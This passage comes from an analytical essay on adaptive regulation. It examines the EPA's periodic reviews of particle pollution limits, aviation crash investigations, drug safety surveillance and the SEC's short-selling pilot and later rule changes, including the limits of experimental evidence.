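The most ambitious proposal comes from Georgetown University. In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) want Congress to replace the relevant parts of the US statute on agency procedure. They cite a government audit in which 16 rules took an average of about four years, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. That is a small sample from 2009, but it suggests why they find a "proposed rule" followed by a "final rule" so unsatisfactory. They want rulemaking to be "iterative by default", with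 periodic updates that agencies are required and funded to make. A rule would stay in force if an agency missed an update, because they think sunset clauses would worsen regulatory paralysis.

They also want rules to have *tunable parameters*, numbers that an agency can adjust without starting again. For example, a rule against harmful viral posts could limit how many times users may repost a message, and the agency could raise or lower the limit as it learned. In what they call *policy sandboxes*, agencies would test such requirements under closer supervision than usual, whereas most existing sandboxes relax the rules.

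### Quick drafting and flexible demands

"Agile regulation" can refer to agile work inside an agency, such as how it writes a rule, or to agility built into what the rule requires. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) of a discussion among officials, academics and businesspeople makes this distinction. A regulator can have either without the other, and it can have both without learning anything about its rules' results.

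The boiler agency could use a small team and a shared task board to write its inspection rule in four months, then leave the rule unchanged for thirty years. Or it could drop annual inspections and require landlords to keep carbon monoxide below a certain level. Landlords could then switch to cheaper sensors without waiting for the agency to amend the rule. King counts such performance standards as agile, and they do adapt well to new technology. But if the permitted level was too high, it would stay too high until somebody collected the evidence and changed it.

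The academy's telehealth example shows a regulator changing its demands very quickly. In March 2020 the US health department said it would waive certain privacy penalties for doctors who treated patients over ordinary video services such as Zoom. This was probably the right decision in a pandemic, but its speed doesn't show whether it helped the department write better privacy rules. That depends on what records the department kept of leaks and of the care patients received.

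Of the academy's nine tenets, only the last is mainly about learning, and half of it concerns the agency's own procedures. Participants in the discussion at George Washington University worried that flexible rules might give authority to the companies they regulate. Several thought agile regulation mostly restated a need for innovation that many people in agencies already recognised.

### Where the comparison fails

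Users can leave a product they dislike, but people affected by a regulation cannot switch to another one. A patient who dislikes the booking app can telephone the clinic, while neither a landlord nor the tenant whom a boiler rule is supposed to protect can choose a different rule. Users' freedom to leave protects them from bad versions and quickly alerts developers to problems. The manifesto's support for late changes also assumes that the customer wants them, whereas a regulator's changes affect people who may never have asked for any.

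The usual reply to this objection is to begin with volunteers. In the schemes the World Economic Forum describes, firms apply to take part, agree to safeguards and share their data. This answers the objection for the firms, but not for people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians near a driverless bus. Firms that volunteer may also be more competent than those that don't, so a rule that works for them could fail for the others.

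Cohen and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that software users are not so free, because platforms lock people in and experiment on them without their knowledge. They would make companies register such experiments and submit to oversight modelled on that of research with human subjects, and they suggest drawing on the same tradition to supervise agencies' experiments. People still couldn't leave, but someone independent would have considered beforehand how an experiment might affect them.

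Regulators also get feedback more slowly than software developers, and this difference is harder to overcome. The Canadian Digital Service (2022) notes that automated tests usually check software in seconds, and live users reveal many remaining faults within days. Harm from a regulated product can take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agency can sometimes observe a digital company's response directly, by using its app or reading its terms of service. This would let an agency find out the next morning whether a platform had obeyed the limit on reposting. It would take much longer to learn whether fewer people believed a false rumour about a medicine, and longer still to learn whether fewer fell ill. Fast monitoring therefore speeds up learning about compliance far more than learning about harm. The wait for reliable evidence of harm depends on how rare the harm is and how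 much it varies by chance.

Rolling back a rule does not recover what people spent to comply with it. If the boiler agency required a new type of valve and then repealed the requirement, landlords would still have paid for the valves. The advocates have two ways to reduce such losses. One is to keep a rule's structure and change only a number, as with tunable parameters. The other, which the Forum recommends, is to use guidance and voluntary standards while a technology is young, and to delay binding rules until it matures.

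Tunable parameters work well when the number is a software setting, but they help much less when changing it requires new machinery or more staff. Starting with voluntary guidance saves firms from wasted investment, but the public bears the risk until the rule becomes binding. Some harms also can't be undone, and Cohen and colleagues cite research on groundwater suggesting that adaptive management may be poorly suited to irreversible damage. Software has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since restoring an earlier version does not retrieve leaked patient records.

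A company also has a fairly clear idea of success. If the app sells and patients keep using it, the developers can carry on, even if they disagree about everything else. But people often fight over what a regulator's goals should be. Rosenthal (2022), a public policy scholar at Berkeley writing for the IBM Center for the Business of Government, observes that agile government presumes existing authority and a fairly stable political consensus. Those conditions hold when a government is carrying out a popular programme, but not when a legislature is still arguing.

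In reply, the academy recommends that agencies set objectives early and choose measurable results for each. This helps an agency whose statute has already settled the main question, but it doesn't determine whose satisfaction counts. The academy is unclear on this point. It asks agencies to seek feedback from the households that rules are meant to benefit, yet in its account of a workplace safety programme the "customer" is the business. A factory owner and a machine operator may want opposite things from a rule on machine guards, in which case revising the rule repeatedly won't satisfy both. Rosenthal still hopes that legislatures could use trials to make smaller, more regular adjustments. That seems plausible where the parties agree on the goal but disagree about how to achieve it.

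Finally, the law limits a regulator's use of A/B tests. Patients are unlikely to mind much if half of them get a reminder on a different day, but landlords who have to pay for inspections will want to know why others in their street don't. The Forum itself holds, as a principle of fairness, that businesses with the same characteristics should face the same requirements. It tries to reconcile this with testing through open eligibility, published results and time limits, after which any change in the rule should apply to everyone. These measures make unequal treatment temporary and easier to justify, though a small firm could still lose its market to a favoured rival before the trial ends.

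Courts may also object to experiments on cost-benefit grounds. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is why a US appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission experiment with stock exchange fees in 2020. Requiring an agency to show costs and benefits in advance is awkward for any experiment, since an agency that already knew them would have less need to run one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that Congress must expressly authorise experiments. This would remove one legal obstacle, but an agency would still have to choose a pilot that was fair enough to defend and large enough to produce useful evidence.

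### Which practices survive

Agencies can adopt the retrospective almost unchanged, because it involves their own staff and places no burden on the parties they regulate. In the incident-reporting example, a monthly meeting about late warnings would probably have revealed the agency's backlog long before the formal review did.

Short cycles, minimal first versions and user feedback also work for the parts of a scheme that are easy to change and quick to observe. The agency could try its incident form on five developers and two hospitals, see which questions they misunderstood, and correct it within two weeks. It could revise its guidance the same way, provided it kept old versions available and told everyone what had changed. This approach doesn't suit the three-day deadline, which is hard to change and takes longer to judge.

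An agency can run pilots as its version of A/B tests, where the law permits them and it can justify treating similar firms differently for a while. It can only partly roll back a rule, because it can reserve the power to suspend the deadline if it causes trouble but can't return the money developers have spent. It therefore has more reason than a software company to find mistakes before the release.

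## Have regulators done this, and did their rules improve?

A few American regulators were revising their rules from planned evidence decades before the term "agile development" came into use. In at least one case, the limits on particles in outdoor air, the rule now fits the science much better than it used to. The case histories don't establish whether people are healthier or safer than they would have been under a fixed rule. Such programmes are rare. McCray and colleagues searched for them across the US government and identified five.

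### The search

McCray and colleagues started with an effort to weed out regulations that President George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992, which gave every agency 90 days to re-examine its rules and report back. Two government lawyers later summarised the reports of nearly 40 agencies, but the researchers found only eleven programmes in the summary worth following up. Administrative lawyers, officials and others suggested twelve more. Nine government-wide schemes, most of them presidential orders or acts of Congress, brought the total to 32.

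McCray and colleagues first checked whether each initiative had happened and had dealt with the substance of rules, not just with paperwork. More than half failed this test. Six were policy statements in which an agency promised to review its rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ever carried out its plan to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules.

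McCray and colleagues then applied the two conditions for planned adaptation: a prior commitment to re-examine the rule and an effort to produce new evidence. A few agencies had changed or dropped rules without finding out what effects the rules had had. Several others had studied their rules and left them unchanged. The road safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on the effects of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

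The five programmes that passed cover air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. In the two nutrition programmes, panels of the National Academies, an independent scientific body, update the recommended intake of nutrients for people and for about 30 kinds of animals. The human standards used to be reviewed about every five years. Since core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, each review has had to wait until enough sponsors pool their money. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed money from nine government agencies, two of them Canadian. Evidently a programme can meet both conditions for decades and still deteriorate if nobody is responsible for funding it.

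The search was informal and depended on what people remembered, so five out of 32 is not a success rate. McCray and colleagues expect that further searching would find more. Six promised review cycles left no trace, which may be the more useful finding because it suggests that an agency's own promise to review its rules is worth little.

### Particles in the air

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to review each limit and the science behind it by the end of 1980, and every five years after that. McCray and colleagues report that Congress added this requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate versions of the law.

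In a review, EPA's research staff first write up what scientists know about the pollutant's effects on health. A committee of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks their work. Policy staff then consider whether the limit still protects the public, and the agency's head, the Administrator, decides. The Administrator may depart from the committee's advice but has to explain why. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called the duty to review the limits every five years "an action-forcing device", meant to stop them from falling too far behind the science.

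The table shows the main limits on particles, in micrograms per cubic metre, from EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. PM10 means particles up to 10 micrometres across, and PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5.

| Year of decision | What the limit covers | Annual average | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 | 260 |
| 1987 | PM10 | 50 | 150 |
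| 1997 | PM2.5 (PM10 limits continue) | 15 | 65 |
| 2006 | PM2.5 | 15 | 35 |
| 2013 | PM2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2020 | PM2.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 9 | 35 |

The changes in the second column mattered at least as much as the falling numbers. The sampler regulators used in 1971 collected particles up to 45 micrometres across, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Most Recent Revision of PM Standard February 2024*. A particle that size weighs nearly 6,000 times as much as one of the same material 2.5 micrometres across, so a limit on total weight is mostly a limit on coarse dust. A town could have met it by damping down its roads, without reducing the fine soot people breathed. EPA caught this because it examined which particles made people ill as well as whether 75 was the right number.

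Congress also gave EPA significantly more money for research on particles than the agency had requested, and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, helped direct a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues consider this the most fully developed example of planned adaptation they found. The stakes were high enough to justify it. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation to clean air rules, and one outside calculation attributed 90 per cent of those benefits to controlling particles. Together these estimates, both very uncertain, imply that controlling particles accounted for about two-thirds of the benefits of federal regulation.

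EPA has never finished a scheduled review of the particle limits on time. It missed the first deadline by more than six years, and later reviews took about ten, nine, six and eight years. Several reviews of air standards began only after lawsuits led to court orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* (2015) notes that the 2013 revision was also partly a response to a court order. McCray and colleagues think a longer cycle might be adequate because the science moves slowly, and a House bill, the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, proposed ten years. If EPA met a ten-year deadline, it might well complete as many reviews as it does now, with fewer lawsuits. But if it overran by as much as it does now, Americans could wait fifteen years for a review.

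Some of the reviews led EPA to loosen limits on other pollutants, and in 2006 it dropped the annual limit on PM10.

### The fight over the 2024 limit

The latest revision has strained this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) describes how EPA announced in 2018 that it would speed up its reviews, and disbanded a specialist panel of the kind that had long advised its staff. A majority of the main advisory committee then favoured keeping the annual PM2.5 limit at 12. Members who wanted a lower limit cited studies that linked particles to deaths in places already below 12, but the majority thought the studies too uncertain. In December 2020 the Administrator kept the limit, noting that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5, above the limit.

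After President Biden took office, a new Administrator replaced the committee's members and began reconsidering the limit. EPA's staff wrote a supplement covering studies published since the last assessment. This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest recommended one between 10 and 11. In 2024 the Administrator chose 9.

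It is hard to say how much of this reversal came from new evidence. Some new studies found harm at lower concentrations than before, but a new Administrator had also chosen new committee members. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) notes that agency staff had concluded in 2020 that the evidence cast doubt on the limit of 12. The case for a lower limit therefore did not depend on the new appointments or rest only on the later studies. Still, the episode shows a weakness in the design. The committee is supposed to keep the science at a distance from the politics, but the Administrator both picks its members and makes the final decision.

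Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit in court. EPA at first defended it. Under the second Trump administration, the agency told the court that it planned to write a replacement, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to strike the limit down instead. In the motion, as quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams, EPA "confesses error" and asks for a ruling before February 2026, when it was due to identify the areas that exceeded the limit. It argues that the law allows a revision only after a "thorough review" of all the science, that the 2022 supplement was not such a review, and that the agency should have considered costs.

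If the court had agreed, the limit would have gone back to 12 without anyone reassessing the health evidence, a clear example of what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. In their petition to the Supreme Court, the Kentucky Attorney General and other states make much the same complaint about the 2024 change, objecting that EPA relied on "an intentionally narrow review of a few limited studies".

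On 26 June 2026 the appeals court unanimously upheld the limit. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, Vargas (2026) explains that EPA must still review everything thoroughly every five years but may revise a single limit in between on a narrower body of evidence, as long as it gives good reasons. The judges reasoned that rereading studies unlikely to affect the answer "could delay but not improve the result". The court also confirmed that EPA may not weigh costs when it revises a limit. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that EPA may not weigh them when it sets one.

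That seems sensible, but it helps whoever runs the agency. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the current EPA, which wanted to reconsider the limit, now knows it can do so without a thorough review. It would still need evidence and reasons for a higher number, which a motion to strike down the rule had not required.

Meanwhile, the limit had done little to clean up existing pollution. EPA must designate the areas that exceed the limit before states have to write clean-up plans, and it missed the February 2026 deadline. In July a federal judge in California ordered the agency to finish by 6 February 2027 (Inside Climate News, *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*). In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced that it, other business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court to take the case (*U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air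 Rule*, 2026). EPA still gave notice of its intended designations on 2 October (*Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*).

Areas that EPA classes as moderate have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to meet a particle limit. An area designated in February 2027 would have until the end of 2033, twelve years after EPA decided that the new studies justified another review. *AG Campbell Wins Court Order Requiring EPA to Implement Life-Saving Soot Standards* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites EPA's forecast that meeting the limit everywhere would prevent 4,500 premature deaths in the first year alone. If that is even roughly right, the slow steps after the revision matter as much as the review.

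### Aircraft accidents

The FAA certifies aircraft designs as safe before airlines can use them. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, finds out what the FAA missed. The board keeps teams ready to leave for any civil air crash. After they examine the wreckage and records, the board determines the probable cause and recommends changes that the FAA or others could make to prevent a repeat. FAA staff may help with an investigation, but they may not take part in determining the cause.

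Each accident sets off its own review, so reviews don't follow a fixed schedule. This suits aviation, where crashes are rare and conspicuous and usually leave physical evidence of what went wrong. It would not work for fine-particle pollution, because no doctor can show that the pollution caused a particular death.

The board also learns without waiting for a crash. It studies near misses, keeps a database of accidents to find patterns that no single investigation would reveal, and publishes a "Most Wanted" list of improvements that authorities have yet to make. According to a congressional report that McCray and colleagues cite, the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted more than 80 per cent of them. This is good evidence that authorities act on the investigations, but weaker evidence about safety, because a reworded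 manual and a redesigned door each count as one recommendation, and the recommendations that authorities refuse may be the expensive ones.

### Medicines after approval

A clinical trial tests a new drug on a fairly small and healthy group of adults. After approval, far more people take it, including people who are older, sicker or on other drugs, and doctors prescribe it for conditions it was never tested on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has therefore long collected reports of harmful reactions to drugs already on sale, so it can reconsider what it has approved.

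McCray and colleagues call this a weak form of planned adaptation, mainly because it relies on doctors to recognize and report harm. If a patient on a new painkiller has a heart attack, the doctor has to suspect the drug even though heart attacks are common, accept that the prescription may have been a mistake, and find time to write a report. Many doctors will not do all three. Even if they reported every case, the reports would not show how well the drug works, or for whom.

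The painkiller Vioxx made the problem notorious when its serious side effects became known after it was on the market. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, another part of the National Academies, proposed 25 reforms. The central one was to review everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. The office that had approved the drug would share the decision with a stronger safety office, so that officials would not be judging their own work alone. A public-private partnership would raise money for the necessary studies, partly from manufacturers. None of the other four programmes makes the companies it regulates pay for any of the learning, and it seems fair for those who profit from a drug to help pay for studying its effects. But manufacturers would also have an interest in the results, so somebody else would need to design the studies.

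### Better rules and better results

McCray and colleagues conclude that planned adaptation has been "at least minimally effective in improving policy where it has been tried". That judgement is reasonable for the particle limits if improving policy means bringing a rule closer to current knowledge. The histories also show that such programmes are feasible, even when the stakes are high and the politics are bitter, but not that fewer people died than would have under a fixed rule.

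EPA already had the power to revise its limits, and might have done so once the studies on small particles appeared, even if Congress had never required the five-yearly reviews. McCray and colleagues ask whether the change would have come as readily or as quickly without that requirement, but they can't observe what would have happened. Cars and power stations might also have become cleaner for other reasons. Similarly, flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same period.

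With better data, researchers could compare how fast the air improves in places just above the new limit of 9 and places just below it, which would help measure the effect of a stricter limit. This wouldn't show whether a regulator that reviews its limits on a schedule does better than one that doesn't, because both groups of places are under the same EPA. For that, researchers would have to compare many regulators, and five programmes in such different fields are too few. A regulator can get much firmer evidence about a rule by randomly assigning it to some firms and not others, but no one could sensibly do this with the national process for reviewing air standards.

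### Who assesses, and who decides

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who decide whether to change the rule. Crash investigators don't license aircraft, and the scientists who review the health effects of soot don't set the limit. Four of the five involve the National Academies, which don't let a study's sponsor choose the panel members or approve the draft report.

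Separating the people who assess rules from those who make them is an obvious answer to an agency's reluctance to criticise its own decisions. However, McCray and colleagues cannot show that this separation made these programmes work, because they looked for it in the successes and did not report how common it was among the failures. The National Academies' review of radiation standards did not make the final five, so independent assessors are not enough by themselves.

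The other shared feature is that, where McCray and colleagues traced a programme's origins, the pressure for it had come from outside the agency. Congress imposed the air quality reviews and made the crash investigators independent, and the plans to strengthen drug surveillance originated outside the FDA. No agency in the study had enthusiastically promoted correcting its own rules.

Agencies have understandable reasons for not revisiting their rules. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A regulator that changes its mind may also look weak or open to pressure. Open reviews also make enforcement harder, because a firm facing an expensive requirement will ask why it should comply with something the agency might drop next year, and an inspector has no good answer while the outcome is undecided.

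It is more puzzling that outsiders don't demand reviews, since companies and campaigners spend heavily on contesting new rules and the losers might be expected to welcome a second chance. Firms like stable rules, and McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups fear being outspent if they have to fight the same battle repeatedly. Outsiders also have a lot to lose. For example, the level of an air standard affects whether companies can build new plants or expand old ones (Jenner & Block, *NAAQS*, 2026). Once Congress had created a duty to review, though, outsiders sued to enforce it, and several of the air quality reviews might have started much later without their lawsuits.

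### Orders to review everything

American presidents have repeatedly tried to make every agency review its existing rules. In 1978 President Carter ordered periodic reviews, especially where technology or economic conditions had changed. President Reagan's 1981 order let the White House budget office choose rules for review. President Bush ran a 90-day review in 1992, and President Clinton set up another programme of periodic review in 1993. In 2002, after a request from Congress, the budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. Agencies were supposed to defend 23 of them in writing, but by 2004 the office had apparently abandoned the effort.

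McCray and colleagues call the effect of these orders "at best, unremarkable". Only the 1992 exercise left a public account of what agencies had done, and the economist Murray Weidenbaum, who had advised both Reagan and Bush on regulation, found it hard to identify specific changes that resulted from it. Agencies may have improved some rules under the other orders, but nobody can check because the results weren't published.

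These orders lacked most of what the five successful programmes had. They covered thousands of rules instead of a few important ones, and they provided no research money or independent assessors. An agency with 90 days to examine all its rules has time to find obsolete paperwork, but not to run a ten-year study of lung disease. Outsiders also couldn't easily enforce a president's instruction, whereas they could take EPA to court for missing a statutory deadline.

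In *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of regulatory policy, the OECD reports that regulators under other governments have also often written rules and then failed to monitor, evaluate or update them. Its surveys of 2015, 2018 and 2021 each found that member countries were further behind on evaluating rules after adoption than on the other tools of regulatory management. The OECD also examined 14 proposals for regulating AI and found that most recognised the importance of later evaluation. Because many earlier promises of this kind came to nothing, the money and staff that governments set aside for those evaluations will better predict whether they happen than the wording of the proposals will.

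## Can a regulator test a rule by experiment?

A regulator can test a rule by applying it to some firms and not to others, then comparing the two groups. If the regulator assigns firms by chance or a neutral formula, the rule should be the only systematic difference between the groups. The American stock market regulator ran such a test from 2005 to 2007, and an Indian state used one to try out a new way of auditing factories. Both got fairly clear answers. But the American experiment had not covered a question that arose in the financial crisis that followed, and a court later stopped the same agency from running another experiment.

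### Short selling and the uptick rule

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before having to return them. Someone who sells 100 borrowed shares at $20 receives $2,000. If the price falls to $18, buying them back costs $1,800, leaving a profit of $200 before fees. If the price rises, the short seller loses money. Short selling helps prices reflect bad news, but many people blame it for crashes. They particularly fear a *bear raid*, in which traders sell a share short to push its price down, frighten its owners into selling too, and then buy it back cheaply.

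In 1938, after steep falls in share prices, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted what became known as the *uptick rule*. Traders could sell short only at a price above the last trade, or at the same price if the last change had been upwards. If a share had just fallen from $20.00 to $19.99, a short seller could not sell at $19.99 and had to wait for a buyer at a higher price. The SEC meant the rule to stop short sellers from driving a price down step by step.

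The SEC had little evidence for its rule restricting short sale prices. According to *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), a report by the agency's economists, the original decision drew on two weeks of trading in 20 shares. In 1963 another SEC study concluded that the rule was not working, because traders had sold short heavily despite it during the previous year's crash. In 1976 the agency proposed suspending the rule for some or all shares. The New York Stock Exchange and others warned that prices might become more volatile, and the SEC dropped the idea in 1980. The rule lasted almost 70 years with little change.

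### A thousand stocks without the rule

In 2004 the SEC decided to test what would happen if it lifted its price restrictions on short selling. Officials sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest American companies, by stock exchange and then by the value of their daily trading, and picked every third one. From 2 May 2005, traders could sell these roughly 1,000 stocks short at any price, while the old restrictions continued for the rest.

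Picking every third company isn't quite random, but it gave both groups a similar mix of heavily and lightly traded stocks and kept officials from choosing stocks that would favour one result. The economists also checked that the groups had similar trading volume, short selling, trading costs and price swings before the pilot.

The SEC delayed the planned January start because firms needed time to change their trading systems. It asked nine exchanges and market bodies to publish data on every short sale so that outsiders could do their own analysis. It also announced that, depending on the results, it might abolish the price restrictions for some or all stocks, replace them with a uniform restriction, or leave them unchanged.

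The economists studied the first six months. They measured how much each group had changed from before the pilot, and treated the difference between the two changes as the effect of removing the rule. A general rise in share prices, for example, would affect both groups and cancel out.

| Question | What the SEC's economists found |
|---|---|
| Did short selling increase? | Yes, from 24.4 to 26.3 per cent of trading volume in pilot stocks on the traditional exchanges, with no significant change in the others |
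| Did traders hold more short positions? | No significant difference |
| Did share prices fall? | On the first day, pilot stocks on the traditional exchanges did 0.24 percentage points worse than the others; over six months there was no significant difference |
| Did trading become more expensive? | Traders offered fewer shares at the best quoted prices, but the cost of actual trades hardly changed |
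| Did prices become more volatile? | Somewhat, over five-minute periods; over whole days there was no effect on average, but small stocks became more volatile and large ones less |
| Were there signs of bear raids? | No |

For the last answer, the economists had to infer bear raids from prices, reasoning that a raid should cause a sharp fall followed by a rebound. They found more five-minute reversals among the pilot stocks, but sudden rises that reversed were at least as common as sudden falls that did. This suggests that prices were generally more volatile, not that traders were pushing them down.

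Some of these findings are weaker than they look in the table. The exchanges reported open short positions only once a month, so the economists may have missed an increase. They also warned that manipulators might have behaved well while they knew the SEC was watching, and that traders might act differently if the SEC removed the rule permanently and for every stock.

### Repeal, crisis and a partial return

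The results convinced the SEC to propose abolishing all price restrictions on short selling, in *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006). It received 27 comment letters, most of them in favour. The American Stock Exchange, which listed many small companies, wanted more research on small stocks first. The New York Stock Exchange supported repeal, but pointed out that the market had not fallen sharply and rapidly during the pilot, so nobody had measured the effect of unrestricted short selling in such a fall. It wanted exchanges to be able to propose restrictions for such emergencies.

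In *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), the SEC rejected both requests. It thought the evidence about small stocks was too weak to justify keeping the rule for them, and it wanted the same simple rules everywhere. For that reason it also refused a *circuit breaker*, a restriction that would apply only after a steep fall. The repeal took effect in July 2007.

The SEC also decided not to require the exchanges to keep publishing their short-sale data. The New York Stock Exchange had complained that the data was expensive to produce, and argued that it was no longer needed because researchers had studied the pilot. Dropping the requirement was probably the agency's worst mistake. The SEC needed the data at least as much as before, because it had just extended an experiment on a third of large companies to the entire market, and had admitted that traders might behave differently after a permanent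 repeal.

In the financial crisis that followed, share prices swung violently, bank shares collapsed, and many people blamed the repeal. In April 2009 the SEC proposed several ways of restoring a restriction, and this time it received more than 4,300 letters. In February 2010 it adopted a circuit breaker. If a share falls 10 per cent below the previous day's closing price, then for the rest of that day and all of the next, short sellers have to ask for more than the best price any buyer is offering. According to WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*, two commissioners dissented.

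The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, which explains the 2010 decision, says the agency knew of no specific empirical evidence that the repeal had contributed to the volatility, so it doesn't support treating the decision as the correction of a mistake. Prices had also swung wildly in countries that had kept their restrictions. The SEC's staff studied an early part of September 2008 and found that people selling shares they owned put more pressure on falling prices than short sellers did. Some researchers and companies submitted data that they thought linked the repeal to the volatility, and others submitted data suggesting the opposite.

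The main argument for acting was *investor confidence*, meaning people's trust that markets are fair. Thousands of investors, many companies and several members of Congress had asked for a restriction, although five senators had expressed concerns about the idea. Confidence is a legitimate goal for a financial regulator, since people who think a market is rigged may stay out of it. But the pilot did not measure confidence, and the SEC did not show that a circuit breaker would restore it.

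The SEC's decision to restore a restriction seems to have been mostly political. What the agency had learned had more influence on the form of the restriction. It adopted one that would have covered about 4 per cent of stocks on an average day between 2001 and 2009, rather than bringing back the uptick rule for every stock every day. This choice is consistent with the pilot's finding that the old rule did little good in normal trading, and the new restriction resembles the emergency measure that the SEC had refused in 2007.

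### Can a test in calm markets answer for a crisis?

The New York Stock Exchange was right that a pilot run in a calm market can't directly show what a rule does in a panic. A rule may matter then even if it makes no difference on ordinary days. Including more stocks would not have helped, because all of them would have been trading in the same calm market.

The SEC did have other evidence about crises, from earlier studies of the market falls of 1962, 1976, 1987 and 2000–01. The results were mixed, but the studies generally found that the uptick rule had not prevented short selling when prices were plunging. They are weaker evidence than the pilot because they lacked its carefully matched groups, but they examined a more relevant situation.

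The pilot was also more relevant to the 2010 rule than either side seems to have noticed. A fall in one company's shares triggers the circuit breaker, whether or not the whole market crashes, and individual shares collapse even in good times. The SEC's staff calculated that 1.3 per cent of stocks would have triggered it on an average day between 2004 and 2006. If the proportion was similar among the 1,000 pilot stocks, about a dozen of them fell by 10 per cent on an average day. Researchers could compare how those stocks traded afterwards with how stocks still under the uptick rule traded after similar falls. That would be a fair test of a restriction on short selling after a sudden fall, but not of one during a general panic.

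The SEC could have tested the old rule in a general panic by keeping it on a randomly chosen tenth of stocks after 2007, through the crisis. The companies in that tenth might reasonably have complained, and the regulations would have been less simple than the agency wanted. In 2010 the SEC also decided against running the circuit breaker as a pilot, so it again had no comparison group.

### When the comparison group changes too

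An experiment like this gives a misleading comparison if the rule also affects firms it doesn't apply to. Economists call this effect a *spillover*.

Suppose short selling makes up 24 per cent of trading in every stock before a pilot. Traders then move some of it to the pilot stocks, where it is easier. Its share rises to 26 per cent in those stocks and falls to 23 per cent in the others, of which there are twice as many. The gap between the groups is now three percentage points, but the total amount of short selling hasn't changed, so an agency would be wrong to expect a full repeal to raise short selling's share of trading by three points.

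Spillovers can also hide an effect. Some funds use a single computer program to sell short hundreds of stocks at once. If two-thirds of those stocks are still under the old rule, the fund may not bother to rewrite the program for the rest. The fund would then change its behaviour only after a full repeal, so the pilot would miss the effect.

The SEC's figures show how hard it is to detect whether a pilot has also changed behavior in the comparison group. Nasdaq's share of short selling in its own stocks rose by 3.9 percentage points in the pilot group, probably because traders no longer needed to send orders elsewhere to avoid the restriction. It also rose by 1.3 points in the comparison group, so the economists subtracted one from the other and got an effect of 2.6 points. This is correct if the 1.3 points came from some general change in the market. But the data also fit the explanation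 that traders changed their habits for all stocks because of the pilot, in which case the true effect was closer to 3.9 points.

The same thing can happen outside financial markets. If the boiler agency required annual inspections for half the landlords in a town, the town's engineers would be busier, and tenants of the other landlords might wait longer for repairs. The inspected homes would look safer than the others, partly because the others had become more dangerous. The agency could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to one rule or the other. It would then need many towns, because the reliability of the comparison depends largely on the number of towns rather than on the number of boilers.

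### One experiment, hundreds of tests

Because the SEC published its data, outsiders could check its work, and four groups of researchers had done so before it adopted the repeal. Economists kept studying the pilot for years afterwards because two comparable groups of large companies are rare and the data were free. They asked whether the threat of short selling had changed how much companies invested, how they kept their accounts, how many patents they obtained and what they paid their auditors.

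In *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues explain why many of the resulting discoveries may be false. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. If economists tested 300 outcomes that the pilot had not affected, about 15 would still appear to show an effect. Journals prefer positive findings, so readers might see those 15 and few of the other 285. This could happen even if every study were competent and ran only one test.

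Heath and colleagues propose that researchers demand stronger evidence the more tests have already been run on the same experiment. They applied this approach to the short-sale pilot and to another heavily studied set of legal changes, and found that many published results might well be false positives.

The SEC's economists had already faced the problem on a smaller scale. They ran 42 tests, comparing the two groups' share returns in two markets on each of 21 days around the launch. About two tests should have come out significant by chance alone. One significant result was the 0.24-point difference on the first day. Another was a difference on 26 April, before the pilot began, so the pilot is very unlikely to have caused it. The first-day result is more credible because the economists had a reason to expect any effect on prices to appear that day, but relying on it heavily would be unwise.

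Reusing the pilot's data does much less damage to its main conclusion. The SEC repealed the rule largely because its economists had looked for harm and not found it, whereas repeated testing tends to produce false evidence of effects. The danger for the SEC was that its tests might have been too weak to detect real harm. An agency that publishes data from an experiment should also publish, before the experiment starts, a short list of the questions it is supposed to answer. Readers can then give those answers more weight than later findings from the same data. An agency can also produce false findings itself by checking one indicator repeatedly until an effect appears.

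### The experiment that a court stopped

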